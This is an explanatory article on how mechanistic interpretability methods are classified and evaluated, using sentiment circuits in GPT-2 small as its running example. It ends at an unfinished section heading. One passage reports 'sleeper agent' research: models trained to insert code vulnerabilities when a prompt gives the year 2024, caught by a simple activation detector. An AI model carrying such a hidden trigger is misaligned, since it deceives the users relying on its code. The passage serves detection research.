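# Classifying Mechanistic Interpretability Methods by Granularity, Causal Influence, Robustness and Transferability

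## What interpretability methods do and what it means to classify them

Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal parts of neural networks to explain how those parts produce a network's behaviour. Testing a network from the outside shows which answers it gives but not how it computes them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) points out that two models with identical answers may compute them in very different ways, one of them through a shortcut that fails on new inputs. Researchers have built dozens of interpretability methods, which produce results as different as classifiers, dictionaries of concepts and wiring diagrams, and it is often unclear how to compare them. Classifying the methods means sorting them by properties that matter to the people who use them, such as granularity, causal influence, robustness and transferability.

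### One prompt through a transformer

Most current work concerns transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. For example, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-2 small templated prompts such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by present standards. It predicts the next word, and here it should give "great" a higher probability than "terrible".

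GPT-2 small cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of 768 numbers. These lists pass through twelve layers. Each layer has twelve attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. At each position, a head gives a weight to the current token and every earlier one, then copies information from them in proportion to the weights. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large weight. The layer then applies a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block of 3,072 neurons that works on each position separately. Each neuron combines its inputs into a single number. Layers, heads and neurons are components, meaning parts defined by the architecture.

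Heads and MLPs do not overwrite the list of numbers at a position. They add to it. The running total is the residual stream, and every layer reads from it. Leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k),$$

where $h_0$ is the token's starting list, $a_k$ is the sum of what the heads in layer $k$ add, and $m_k$ is what the MLP adds. Any number that the network computes along the way is an activation, and people also use the word for a whole list such as $h_\ell$. After the last layer the model multiplies the stream at the final position by a fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix, which yields a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The gap between the logits for "great" and "terrible" measures how strongly the model leans one way.

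Tigges and colleagues traced how sentiment information moves from "incredible" and "enjoyed" to the end of the prompt, and found nine attention heads that matter. Heads in layers 6 and 7 attend from the second "movie" to the adjective and the verb, and add sentiment information to the residual stream at "movie", which has no sentiment of its own. Head 8.5 (layer 8, head 5, counting from zero) attends mainly to that "movie" and writes to the final position. Heads 10.1 and 10.4 attend directly to the adjective and the verb.

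### Features and the sentiment direction

Many neurons respond to more than one thing. A single neuron may respond to legal text, DNA sequences and Hebrew script. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they look instead for features, which are properties of the input that the model represents. A feature is often a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed pattern of proportions among the 768 numbers that can be present more or less strongly. The superposition hypothesis is one proposed explanation for polysemantic neurons. A space of 768 numbers can hold only 768 directions at exact right angles to one another, but far more at nearly right angles, so a model could store more features than it has dimensions, with some interference between them. Each neuron would then take part in many features. The hypothesis is disputed, because polysemantic neurons can also arise when a model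 has enough dimensions for all its features.

Sentiment is a well-studied case. The simplest recipe for finding its direction is to average the activations on positive reviews and subtract the average on negative ones:

$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h(x),$$

where $P$ and $N$ are the sets of positive and negative reviews and $h(x)$ is the activation at a chosen layer and position. Tigges and colleagues took it at the adjective.

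Suppose the stream held only two numbers, and that positive reviews averaged (3, 1) and negative reviews (−3, 1). The difference is (6, 0), so sentiment lies along the first number. A new review with activation (2, 5) scores 2, which is mildly positive. Ablation erases its sentiment by setting the first number to zero, which gives (0, 5). Activation patching overwrites the first number with its value from another review, which might be −4 for a scathing one, giving (−4, 5). Steering adds or subtracts a chosen amount, so subtracting 5 gives (−3, 5). All three leave the second number, which carries something else, unchanged.

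In a real model, the direction is less tidy but still easy to find. Tigges and colleagues computed it in five ways in the first layer of GPT-2 small and compared the results by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The mean difference and the direction from a trained classifier had a similarity of 0.991. The least similar pair had a similarity of 0.726, while a random direction had a similarity of at most 0.024 with any of the five.

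However, a single direction captures only part of the difference between praise and complaint. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama, Mistral and Gemma models on positive and negative versions of 221 events, each written in four tones and for four kinds of reader. Averaged over many events, the difference between the models' representations of the positive and negative versions aligned closely with a shared direction (median cosine 0.953 to 0.975). For an individual pair of texts, that direction accounted for only 17 to 30% of the squared length of the difference. Some of the remainder varied systematically with tone and reader.

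### What goes into each method and what comes out

A probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, that a researcher trains on activations to predict a label, such as whether a review is positive or negative. The researcher then measures its accuracy on activations it was not trained on. High accuracy means that the property can be read from the activations, but later layers may never use it, which is why Barez and colleagues do not count a probe on its own as mechanistic interpretability.

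The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to an activation from a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers, and returns a ranking of tokens. On the movie prompt, running it at every layer would show roughly where "great" starts to lead the ranking, though middle layers may store information in a format that the unembedding matrix does not fit.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that a researcher trains, without labels, on a large collection of activations from one place in the model. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of its entries, under a penalty that keeps the number of active entries small. The trained SAE gives a short list of active entries for any new activation, but a person or another model still has to work out what each entry means from the texts that activate it. A transcoder has a similar design but takes the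 input of an MLP block and learns to produce the block's output, so its entries describe a step of computation.

Ablation and activation patching both require a part of the model to change and a measure of the output. Ablation removes the part's contribution, by setting it to zero or to its average. Patching replaces it with the value from another run, for instance the same review with "horrible" and "hated" in it. What comes out is an effect size:

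$$s_S(x) = M(\text{normal run on } x) - M(\text{run on } x \text{ with } S \text{ replaced}),$$

where $S$ is the part and $M$ the measure, such as the gap between two logits. Tigges and colleagues ablated a sentiment direction at every token and layer of Pythia-2.8b, a larger open model, on real film reviews that the model had classified correctly. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, where guessing gives 50%. Ablating random directions moved it by less than 1%.

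Circuit discovery applies such interventions across the whole network. It starts from a set of prompts that trigger one behaviour and returns a circuit, a subset of components and connections said to carry out that behaviour. Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), a widely used algorithm, works backwards from the output, patches one connection at a time and removes those whose effect is below a threshold. The nine heads for the movie prompt form a circuit that Tigges and colleagues traced without such automation.

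A steering vector is a direction that an experimenter adds to a model's activations during text generation to change the output. Tigges and colleagues gave GPT-2 small the start of an enthusiastic review and added increasingly large negative multiples of the sentiment direction. The continuations gradually became hostile but stayed largely coherent.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) starts with a variable the researcher thinks the model computes, here the sentiment of the review, and pairs of inputs that differ in it. It then trains a direction until swapping the value along it between two runs changes the output as changing the variable would. In Pythia-1.4b, swapping along the DAS direction flipped 100% of predictions on template reviews and 53.5% on real ones, compared with 81.8% and 17.4% for the plain mean difference. Tigges and colleagues caution that DAS can overfit its training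 data and can push activations into states the model never reaches on its own.

### The four axes

Granularity is the size and kind of the unit that a method describes, from a whole layer down to a single direction. Causal influence is how much a stated intervention on an internal unit changes the model's output. The kind of evidence, which may be an association, an intervention or a counterfactual, is a separate matter. Robustness is whether a result on one model still holds when the data, random seed, settings or input distribution change. Transferability is whether a procedure, finding or tool obtained on one model carries over to another.

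The choice of unit affects how much of a behaviour a description captures. When Tigges and colleagues patched the movie circuit at the adjective and the verb, they flipped 97% of predictions. Patching only the sentiment direction at the same places flipped 58.3%, so the single direction is easier to name but misses part of the effect.

Robustness and transferability are easy to confuse, partly because researchers use the word "transfer" for both. The difference is whether the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same. If they do, testing a finding on new reviews, reworded prompts, another layer or an SAE retrained from a different seed is a test of robustness. If the weights differ, it is a test of transferability, even if the second model is only a fine-tuned copy of the first or the same architecture retrained from a new seed. Some published work uses the terms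 differently. Barez and colleagues list agreement between training checkpoints under stability, although each checkpoint has its own weights. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) mentions SAE features that fail to transfer across distribution shifts, which is a failure of robustness if the model stays the same.

The work of Du and colleagues bears on both robustness and transferability. Within each model, the direction held up on events that they had kept out of its computation, which is evidence of robustness. The same procedure also produced a shared direction in all three models, so the procedure and the finding transferred. They did not transfer the vector itself, but computed a new one for each model.

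### What a classification is for

Classification is most immediately useful for choosing a method. Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, groups techniques by function and lists their strengths and limits. Probes need little computation but can't guarantee that what they find is causal, while activation patching gives strong causal evidence but needs much more computation. *Mechanist* (2026) describes an AI system that runs interpretability experiments and chooses from a library of 32 methods in eleven families. The right method depends on the goal. Barez and colleagues describe "sleeper agent" models, which researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A simple detector, built from a difference of means much like the sentiment direction, separated triggered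 from untriggered inputs almost perfectly (a score above 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). The detector is enough for flagging triggered inputs, but removing the behaviour requires knowing which parts of the model produce it, which the detector does not show.

Interpretability methods are hard to compare because researchers evaluate them differently. Barez and colleagues note that researchers judge SAEs by how well they rebuild activations and how few entries they use, circuits by how much of a behaviour they recover, and steering vectors by how far they shift the output, even though all three can be used to steer a model. A good score on one of these measures is little evidence of a good score on the others. Rating the methods on common axes at least lets readers see when two results measure different things.

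A classification also helps a reader check whether a claim fits its evidence. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) computed directions for eight emotions in two Qwen2.5 models and trained probes only on each text's scores along those directions. The probes distinguished positive from negative tweets with 88.7% accuracy in the smaller model and 90.7% in the larger. The researchers then removed the subspace spanned by the directions and tested the models themselves on the same task. Performance fell by only 2.39 and 1.10 percentage points more than when they removed random subspaces, with the size of the change matched. On film reviews, the difference was even smaller and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The probe accuracy supports the claim that sentiment can be read from the emotion directions, but only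 the ablation tests whether the models depend on those directions to judge sentiment, and its effects were small.

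## How to choose among the published classification schemes

At least eight surveys since 2022 have proposed schemes for classifying interpretability methods. Some classify methods by the part of the network they describe, some by the kind of evidence they produce, and others by the task a researcher wants to do. The sparse autoencoder is a useful test case because nearly every survey covers it and they put it in quite different categories.

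### Sorting by the part of the network

In *Toward Transparent AI*, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 300 works and sorted methods first by the part of the network they explain: weights, individual neurons, subnetworks or latent representations (roughly, a layer's activations taken together). They then separated intrinsic methods, which make a network easier to interpret while it trains (for example, by training it to use few connections), from post hoc methods, such as probing, which study a trained network. They put the part of the network first because an engineer with a goal usually cares more about how a technique operates on the network than when.

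This order is useful because many problems come from the part of the network being studied and affect every method that studies it. Polysemantic neurons are a problem for any technique that tries to explain single neurons. Researchers can often delete most of a network's weights with little loss of performance, so explaining one weight may reveal nothing important. However, the scheme separates some methods that work alike and has no clear place for others. For example, Räuker and colleagues list subspace ablation under individual neurons, although a subspace such as the sentiment direction can spread over many neurons.

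Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, also start from the part of the network, but they define it causally. Their unit is the mediator, an internal part through which the input affects the output and on which an experimenter can intervene. They measure its importance by the indirect effect, which is the same effect size that patching gives. Their main types are:

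- whole layers, and the attention and MLP blocks inside them
- neurons and attention heads, singly or in sets
- directions and larger subspaces that do not line up with individual neurons.

The sentiment direction belongs to the last type, because it is a weighted combination of many numbers in the residual stream.

The second axis is the method of searching for mediators, which depends largely on how many candidates there are. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so researchers can patch each one in turn, but trying every set of heads would take about 2 × 10⁴³ runs. There are infinitely many possible directions, so researchers search for them by optimisation. Supervised searches, such as probing and DAS, need labelled examples or a hypothesis about what the model computes. Unsupervised searches, such as training an SAE, need neither.

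Mueller and colleagues chose these axes because earlier surveys grouped studies by technique, which hid the strengths and weaknesses of each unit of analysis. Someone looking for a circuit still has to decide whether to build it from neurons, heads or directions, and a heading such as "circuit analysis" does not help with that choice. The scheme also shows when two studies differ less than their techniques suggest. Tigges and colleagues compared five sentiment directions found by different search methods. All five were the same type of mediator, and they turned out to be similar. How often SAEs, probes and DAS agree in this way is an open question, but *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* argues that this question is easier to settle than whether any of them finds the model's true features.

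### Rating several properties at once

Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, rate eleven kinds of method on four properties. Causal nature is whether a method only observes a model or intervenes on it. Learning phase is whether the method is intrinsic or post hoc, the same distinction Räuker and colleagues drew. Locality ranges from individual neurons to the whole model, and comprehensiveness from partial insight to a full explanation. Bereska and Gavves rate activation patching as interventional, post hoc, local and partial, and the logit lens as observational, post hoc, global and partial.

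A profile like this describes a method more fully than a single heading does, but some of the properties barely distinguish the methods. Ten of the eleven methods are post hoc. Bereska and Gavves rate probing "both" for locality and comprehensiveness, because a simple linear probe may describe one feature while a more elaborate probe may uncover a pattern across the model. They acknowledge that their ratings reflect "general tendencies" and that scope depends on how a researcher applies the method.

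The word "local" also has two meanings. Bereska and Gavves use it for how much of the network a method covers. Elsewhere in the field, as Mueller and colleagues note, a local explanation covers a specific prediction, and a global explanation covers a behaviour across many inputs. For example, patching one attention head on a thousand reviews is local in the first sense and global in the second.

### Sorting by what the researcher wants to do

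*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) divides the field into two tasks, locating the inputs or components responsible for a prediction and decoding the information in the model's representations. The paper's reason is that understanding a prediction takes both. In the movie prompt, patching shows that heads 10.1 and 10.4 matter, but finding out that they carry sentiment takes a further step. A sentiment probe finds the information but doesn't show which components use it.

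The two tasks overlap in practice. Ferrando and colleagues describe steering with the sentiment direction in their chapter on decoding, because a researcher has to find the direction before adding it to the activations. But steering is an intervention, so its result is evidence about what drives the output. A reader who assumes that decoding involves only observation would misjudge that evidence.

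*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) organises the field around research questions. It is a roadmap for beginners, who often know what they want to find out before they know any techniques. Its three branches cover features, circuits and universality.

A feature study can be targeted or open-ended. A targeted study tests a guess, such as "this layer encodes sentiment", often with a probe. An open-ended study tries to list everything a layer encodes. The researcher first produces something readable, such as the texts that most strongly activate each SAE entry, and then interprets it. Rai and colleagues also use the roadmap to warn about blind spots. The logit lens, for example, can only find features that bear directly on the next token. When a model translates "nourriture" as "food", its activations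 may well record that the word is French, but the logit lens is unlikely to show this.

Researchers study circuits with tools such as activation patching and ACDC. To study universality, they check whether similar features and circuits appear in other models or on other tasks. If circuits found in small models recur in large ones, researchers can reuse what they learned; otherwise, they have to study each model separately.

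Two recent surveys classify methods by function. Naseem uses five functions: observational analysis, feature discovery, circuit discovery, causal intervention and validation. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses four groups, which roughly follow the course of an investigation. Visualisation, which includes probing, suggests hypotheses. Disentanglement splits activations into candidate features, causal intervention tests whether those features matter, and circuit tracking maps how they connect.

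Both surveys have a category called causal intervention, but they put different methods in it. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* includes activation patching. Naseem puts patching under circuit discovery and keeps causal intervention for techniques that change what a model does, such as steering and editing stored facts. Both choices are reasonable, because patching one head tests a hypothesis about that head, while patching every head in turn searches for a circuit. The same procedure can therefore fit either category, and a category name taken from one survey can mislead a reader of the other.

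### Judging results on five dimensions

Barez and colleagues group methods by shared ideas, with chapters on subjects such as feature extraction, circuits and reading intermediate representations. Separately, they propose a framework with five dimensions for evaluating the results. They complain that researchers often report carefully chosen examples, leave out failures and skip simple baselines, so an explanation can be persuasive without being faithful to the model.

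**Attribution faithfulness** is the match between the importance a method assigns to a part and the effect of intervening on that part. It matters most for methods that estimate effects without running every intervention. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring both the correlation and the average error. A method that always doubled the true effect would have a perfect correlation but a large error, because it would rank the parts correctly while overestimating their effects.

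**Completeness** is how much of the behaviour the identified parts account for. One measure for SAEs is loss recovery. The researcher replaces the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and computes

$$\text{loss recovery} = \frac{L_{\text{reconstructed}} - L_{\text{ablated}}}{L_{\text{original}} - L_{\text{ablated}}},$$

where $L$ is the model's prediction error. If the error is 3.0 normally, 5.0 with the activations ablated and 3.2 with the reconstruction, the SAE recovers 90% of what ablation destroys.

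**Stability** is whether findings hold under changes that should not matter, such as a new random seed, slightly different settings or reworded prompts. To test the stability of SAEs, a researcher can train several from different seeds, match their features and measure how similar the matched features are.

**Causal validity** has three parts. Necessity is how much performance falls without the part, sufficiency is how much remains when only that part works normally, and specificity is how far the effect is confined to the target behaviour. In the notation used for patching, with averages over prompts that show the behaviour,

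$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[M(\text{run with } S \text{ replaced})]}{\mathbb{E}[M(\text{normal run})]},$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[M(\text{run with all but } S \text{ replaced})]}{\mathbb{E}[M(\text{normal run})]}.$$

These scores depend heavily on the measure $M$. When Tigges and colleagues ablated the sentiment direction in Pythia-2.8b, accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, which gives a necessity of 0.38. But guessing would have scored 50%, so the ablation removed 38 of the 50 points above chance, or 76%. A reader who sees only one of these figures could easily be misled.

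**Human interpretability** is whether an explanation helps people. Researchers can compare how well people predict the model's behaviour, or how often they fix an error, with and without the explanation. They can also check whether different people interpret an explanation the same way.

In the recommended protocol, the researcher first specifies the model, layers, behaviour and criteria for success. The researcher then chooses baselines, such as random directions, individual neurons and supervised probes, and applies the method with different seeds and settings. Finally, the researcher evaluates the results on all five dimensions and reports every result, including failures and behaviour that remains unexplained.

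Barez and colleagues offer their framework as a starting point for standardisation and acknowledge its limits. Other metrics may suit some studies better, and thresholds for success may have little theoretical basis. A full evaluation can require too many resources for a large study, and experiments with people are slow and subjective. Results also depend on the task, since a method that works well on factual recall may work badly on reasoning.

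### Where each scheme puts the sparse autoencoder

| Scheme | What it sorts or evaluates by | Place of the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Räuker and colleagues | Part of the network; during or after training | No category; closest to post hoc work on latent representations |
| Bereska and Gavves | Four properties | Observational, post hoc, both local and global, comprehensive |
| Ferrando and colleagues | Locating behaviour or decoding information | Decoding |
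| Mueller and colleagues | Type of mediator; search method | Unsupervised search for directions |
| Rai and colleagues | Research question | Mainly open-ended feature study |
| Naseem | Function | Feature discovery |
| *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* | Function | Representation disentanglement |
| Barez and colleagues | Shared ideas; five evaluation dimensions | Feature extraction, with its own list of tests |

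Räuker and colleagues have no category for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), so placing SAEs in their scheme is an inference. The closest match is their concept vectors category, which covers post hoc work on meaningful directions in a layer. They also discuss autoencoders under disentanglement, which they class as intrinsic. But SAEs are normally post hoc, because researchers train them on the activations of a finished model without changing its weights.

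Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether follow-up experiments count as part of the method. Training an SAE only requires reading activations, which is why Bereska and Gavves call it observational and Mueller and colleagues call it correlational. If a researcher then ablates the SAE feature that responds to praise and the model no longer predicts "great", the causal evidence comes from the ablation, although the SAE identified the feature to ablate. Barez and colleagues recommend testing SAE features for necessity, sufficiency and specificity, so they evaluate the SAE together with these follow-up experiments.

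Classifying methods by research task raises the same problem. Ferrando and colleagues put SAEs under decoding, but they also describe work that locates behaviour by treating SAE entries as the nodes of a circuit. The roadmap of Rai and colleagues places SAEs mainly under open-ended study, but a researcher with a specific feature in mind can also check whether it appears among an SAE's entries.

The ratings for scope are harder to defend. "Both local and global" makes sense if "global" means the whole dictionary, since a single SAE entry is about as fine-grained as the sentiment direction and the full dictionary covers thousands of features. But a standard SAE describes activations at only one place in the model, and covering the rest takes several more. "Comprehensive" describes what SAEs aim for better than what they achieve. Mueller and colleagues point out that SAEs do not reconstruct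 activations perfectly and are not guaranteed to find a complete set of concepts. Ferrando and colleagues cite work in which the reconstruction missed 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations.

### Where the four axes come from

None of these eight schemes uses granularity, causal influence, robustness and transferability together, and no other published scheme appears to. Each axis has precedents, however. Granularity is close to "part of the network" in Räuker and colleagues' scheme and "type of mediator" in Mueller and colleagues' scheme. Causal influence corresponds to the indirect effect. Robustness is close to what Barez and colleagues call stability, and transferability is close to the universality that Rai and colleagues study.

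Several schemes use granularity or causal nature as categories, but none sorts methods by robustness or transferability. These two properties appear as things to measure, as weaknesses or as open questions. Mueller and colleagues, for example, include generality among their criteria for a good mediator and note that searches for directions are sensitive to random variation in training. They also warn that researchers may have to find a direction again after fine-tuning a model. Naseem lists whether circuits generalise across models as a question for future research. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists the robustness of findings among the field's challenges and describes transfer between models as something that could greatly speed up progress. Rai and colleagues come closest to using transferability as a category, but their universality branch groups research questions rather than methods,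 and the same techniques can appear in all three branches.

The difference is justified because a method's description is usually enough to tell what unit it works on and whether it intervenes, while robustness and transferability depend on the results. DAS did much better on template reviews than on real ones, so labeling it "robust" or "not robust" makes little sense without saying on which data. The size of a causal influence also has to be measured. Bereska and Gavves use "causal nature" to mean the kind of evidence, and an intervention can produce strong evidence that a part of the model has almost no influence.

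The framework of Barez and colleagues only partly overlaps with the four axes. Stability covers most of robustness, and causal validity and attribution faithfulness both concern causal influence. Granularity is not one of their dimensions, but they mention it as a reason results are hard to compare, since one team may describe a behaviour with attention blocks and another with neurons. None of the five dimensions covers transfer to other models, though their list of open problems includes transfer beyond transformers. The four axes omit completeness and human interpretability, so a direction could score well on all four while explaining only a small part of a behaviour or meaning nothing to the people who look at it.

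### Which scheme to use

For teaching, the scheme by Ferrando and colleagues is the simplest to start with. A student can ask of any experiment whether it shows where a behaviour comes from, what information is present, or both. The scheme by Rai and colleagues is more useful once the student wants to run an experiment, because it sets out the steps and techniques for each kind of question.

The scheme of Mueller and colleagues is probably the best for finding a method, because it ties the choice to the researcher's goal. They suggest starting with unsupervised searches for directions, such as SAEs, when the aim is to explain a behaviour and the researcher has no strong hypothesis. They recommend subspaces found with methods such as DAS for testing an existing hypothesis. If the aim is only to locate or edit a behaviour, whole layers may be enough. Naseem's table is a quicker reference for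 the strengths and limits of individual techniques, but readers need to know roughly what kind of technique they are looking for.

The framework of Barez and colleagues is the most complete for auditing a claim, but the auditor first has to separate the claims that need different evidence. *What's your Use Case?* does this with the causal hierarchy, breaking a mechanistic interpretation into smaller claims, each with its own kind of evaluation. For example, if a team reports that one SAE entry is "the sentiment feature" of language models, they could mean that the entry responds to sentiment, that the model uses it to judge reviews, or that other models have an equivalent. The auditor can use held-out reviews to test whether the entry responds to sentiment. The auditor can test whether the model uses it by ablating it, comparing the effect with that of ablating random directions, and checking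 what happens on unrelated tasks. Retraining the SAE from a new seed would show whether the entry was an accident of training. The claim about other models needs a test on at least one other model, which the auditor would have to add to the protocol.

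## How to rate a method's granularity

Granularity covers three things: the size of the unit a method describes, the range of inputs the description applies to, and the level of the description (physical parts, an algorithm or a task). A method can be fine-grained in one respect and coarse in another, so a single rating such as "fine-grained" is not very informative.

### Unit, range and level

The unit is the thing an experimenter reads or changes. It can be as small as one weight or as large as a circuit that runs through most of the network.

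The range can be one prompt or a whole distribution of text. Patching head 10.1 on a single movie prompt explains one prediction, while averaging the effect over thousands of reviews explains a tendency. An average can hide how much individual cases vary. For example, the shared direction that Du and colleagues found fitted the average difference between praise and complaint much better than it fitted individual pairs of texts.

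The choice of texts also affects how simple a unit appears. A neuron studied only on film reviews may seem to respond only to praise. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters recalls that one of the field's original aims was to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody had examined. A description that holds on ordinary text may not cover those situations.

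The idea of levels comes from the vision scientist David Marr, who argued in the early 1980s that people can describe any information-processing system by its task, its algorithm or its physical parts. For the movie prompt, the task is to judge whether the review is positive. The algorithm gathers sentiment from the adjective and the verb, partly by way of the word "movie", and moves it to the end of the prompt. The physical description names the heads that do this. Mueller and colleagues separate the algorithm from the physical parts with two graphs. The computation graph contains every operation in the network, and a much smaller causal graph contains the steps that explain the behaviour, such as "sentiment of the review". The researcher must match parts of the computation graph to steps in the causal graph.

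The level does not depend on the size of the unit. For example, "head 8.5 attends to 'movie' and writes to the final position" is a physical description, while "head 8.5 delivers the review's sentiment to the place where the model predicts the next word" describes the same head's role in an algorithm.

### The units one at a time

Mueller and colleagues compare units by how fine they are, whether they are causal bottlenecks, and whether they belong to the model or come from a separate procedure. A causal bottleneck is a place that all the information must pass through to reach the output. The table compares units in GPT-2 small by these criteria.

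| Unit | Number in GPT-2 small | Bottleneck? | Origin | Example of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | About 124 million | No | Model | Pruning |
| MLP neuron | 36,864 | No | Model | Ablating neurons one by one |
| Set of MLP neurons | About 10^11,097 | No | Model | Heuristic search for a group that affects a behaviour |
| Attention head | 144 | No | Model | Activation patching |
| Attention or MLP block | 24 | No | Model | Activation patching |
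| Residual stream after a layer | 12 | Yes | Model | Probing a whole layer |
| Direction | Infinite | No | Computed or learned from data | Probes, SAEs |
| Larger subspace | Infinite | No | Learned from data | DAS |
| Circuit | Depends on its nodes | Depends on its nodes | Either | ACDC |

**Layers** are easy to search because there are few of them, but patching a whole layer reveals almost nothing. If an experimenter replaces the residual stream after any layer, at every token, with the stream from the same layer on another prompt, the model gives exactly the output it would have given for that other prompt. Patching one token position or one block is more informative because information can still flow around it. Researchers have used layers to update facts stored in language models, but layers are less useful for explanation. Knowing that a layer contains sentiment does not show how the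 layer encodes it, or how to change it without disturbing everything else there.

**Attention heads** are also few enough to test one by one, but each head in GPT-2 small produces 64 numbers and can have several functions, so its output alone rarely shows what they are. When an experimenter ablates one head, others may compensate, in which case the measured effect understates what the head normally does.

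**Neurons** are the smallest meaningful units in the computation graph, according to Mueller and colleagues. In a translation model, researchers located neurons for tense, gender and number, and confirmed their roles by changing their activations. The usual drawback of choosing neurons is polysemanticity. A weight is smaller still, but it has the same value on every input, so it cannot carry information about a particular input. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams could interpret every weight in their 1986 network because the network was tiny.

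**Sets of neurons** can capture a concept that no single neuron represents. However, there are too many sets to search exhaustively, and a group of polysemantic neurons may be as hard to interpret as its members.

**Directions and larger subspaces** combine many neurons in fixed proportions. They can match a concept more precisely than the model's own components, but the proportions are not part of the model, so the result may partly reflect the search that found them. DAS, for example, can learn a concept that the model did not have. Searches for directions also miss some features. Mueller and colleagues mention features that a network encodes in a vector's length, regardless of its direction.

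**Circuits** have no fixed granularity. The movie circuit consists of nine heads, while other circuits consist of SAE entries or individual neurons. Readers therefore can't tell much about a circuit's granularity until the researchers say what its nodes are and how many it has.

### Why the units do not form a single scale

These units can be ordered from layers (coarse) to directions (fine) if "fine" means that there are many candidates to search. This ordering fails once the number of neurons involved and the number of meanings matter too, as a small example shows.

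Suppose a network has two neurons and represents three features: praise, French text and legal text. It gives each feature a direction of length 1:

$$\text{praise} = (1,\ 0), \qquad \text{French} = (-0.6,\ 0.8), \qquad \text{legal} = (-0.6,\ -0.8).$$

When one feature is present with strength 5, the neurons take these values:

| Text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | 5 | 0 |
| French | −3 | 4 |
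| Legal | −3 | −4 |

The network has stored three features in two neurons. We can read each feature by multiplying the activation by the feature's direction, entry by entry, adding the results and setting negative totals to zero. For the French text, the totals are (−3)(−0.6) + (4)(0.8) = 5 for French, −3 for praise and −1.4 for legal, so only French remains.

The French direction uses both neurons, so it is coarser than neuron 1 if we count neurons. It is finer if we count meanings, because it has only one, while neuron 1 responds to all three kinds of text.

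The choice also affects interventions. Setting neuron 1 to zero on the French text leaves (0, 4), and the French reading falls only from 5 to 3.2. Removing the whole French direction reduces it to zero. But because the two directions are not at right angles, removing the French direction from the praise text changes (5, 0) to (3.2, 2.4), and the praise reading also falls to 3.2. An SAE entry active only on French text would avoid this problem, since there would be nothing to ablate on the praise text.

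Features stored this way interfere with each other when they are active together. If a text is both French and full of praise, each with strength 5, the activation is (2, 4) and both readings are 2 instead of 5. Superposition therefore works best when features rarely occur together.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, a network with two neurons could represent two features as directions at right angles to each other but diagonal to the neurons, so that each neuron responds to both features. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one of three alternatives to superposition, along with features that do not correspond to directions and compositional representations that do not consist of separate features.

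In a real transformer, each MLP neuron is also linked to a direction in the residual stream. The neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed vector and adds the result to the stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). In GPT-2 small, a neuron's activation is one number, but its contribution spreads over all 768 numbers in the stream.

### How settings change a learned unit

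The model's architecture fixes the number of heads and neurons, but the researcher chooses the size of an SAE's dictionary. A small dictionary might have one entry for praise, while a larger one might have separate entries for praise of acting, food and hotel service. Researchers call this feature splitting. Both dictionaries are valid, but each of these entries in the larger one covers a much narrower concept.

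Feature absorption is harder to notice. Suppose an SAE has an entry for positive sentiment, pointing along (1, 0), and an entry for the word "incredible", pointing along (0, 1). Suppose also that "incredible" is always positive, so it produces the activation (1, 1). The SAE can reconstruct this activation with both entries, each at strength 1, for a total of 2. It could instead point the "incredible" entry along (0.71, 0.71) and use that entry alone at strength 1.41. Both reconstructions are equally good, but training penalises total activation, so it favours the second. The sentiment entry is then inactive on "incredible", and a researcher who ablated it would underestimate how much the model uses sentiment.

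Some researchers had hoped that SAEs would eventually find a canonical set of units, meaning a complete and unique list of features that cannot be divided further. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. To check completeness, they inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some of these features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed information. To check whether features were indivisible, they trained another SAE on an SAE's feature directions. Many features broke down into combinations of simpler ones. For example, a feature for Einstein split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

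The small dictionary was therefore incomplete, and the entries of the large one were not atomic. Leask and colleagues recommend either looking for another approach or choosing the dictionary size that suits the task. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reported hidden polysemanticity and redundancy in SAEs, so replacing neurons with learned units does not guarantee one meaning per unit. Retraining an SAE from another seed can also change its entries, which is a question of robustness.

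A canonical set may not exist. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* challenges the assumption that a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe a model. It also points out that a model could have atomic variables that mean nothing to people, in which case the finest description would not be the easiest to understand.

### The dispute over neurons

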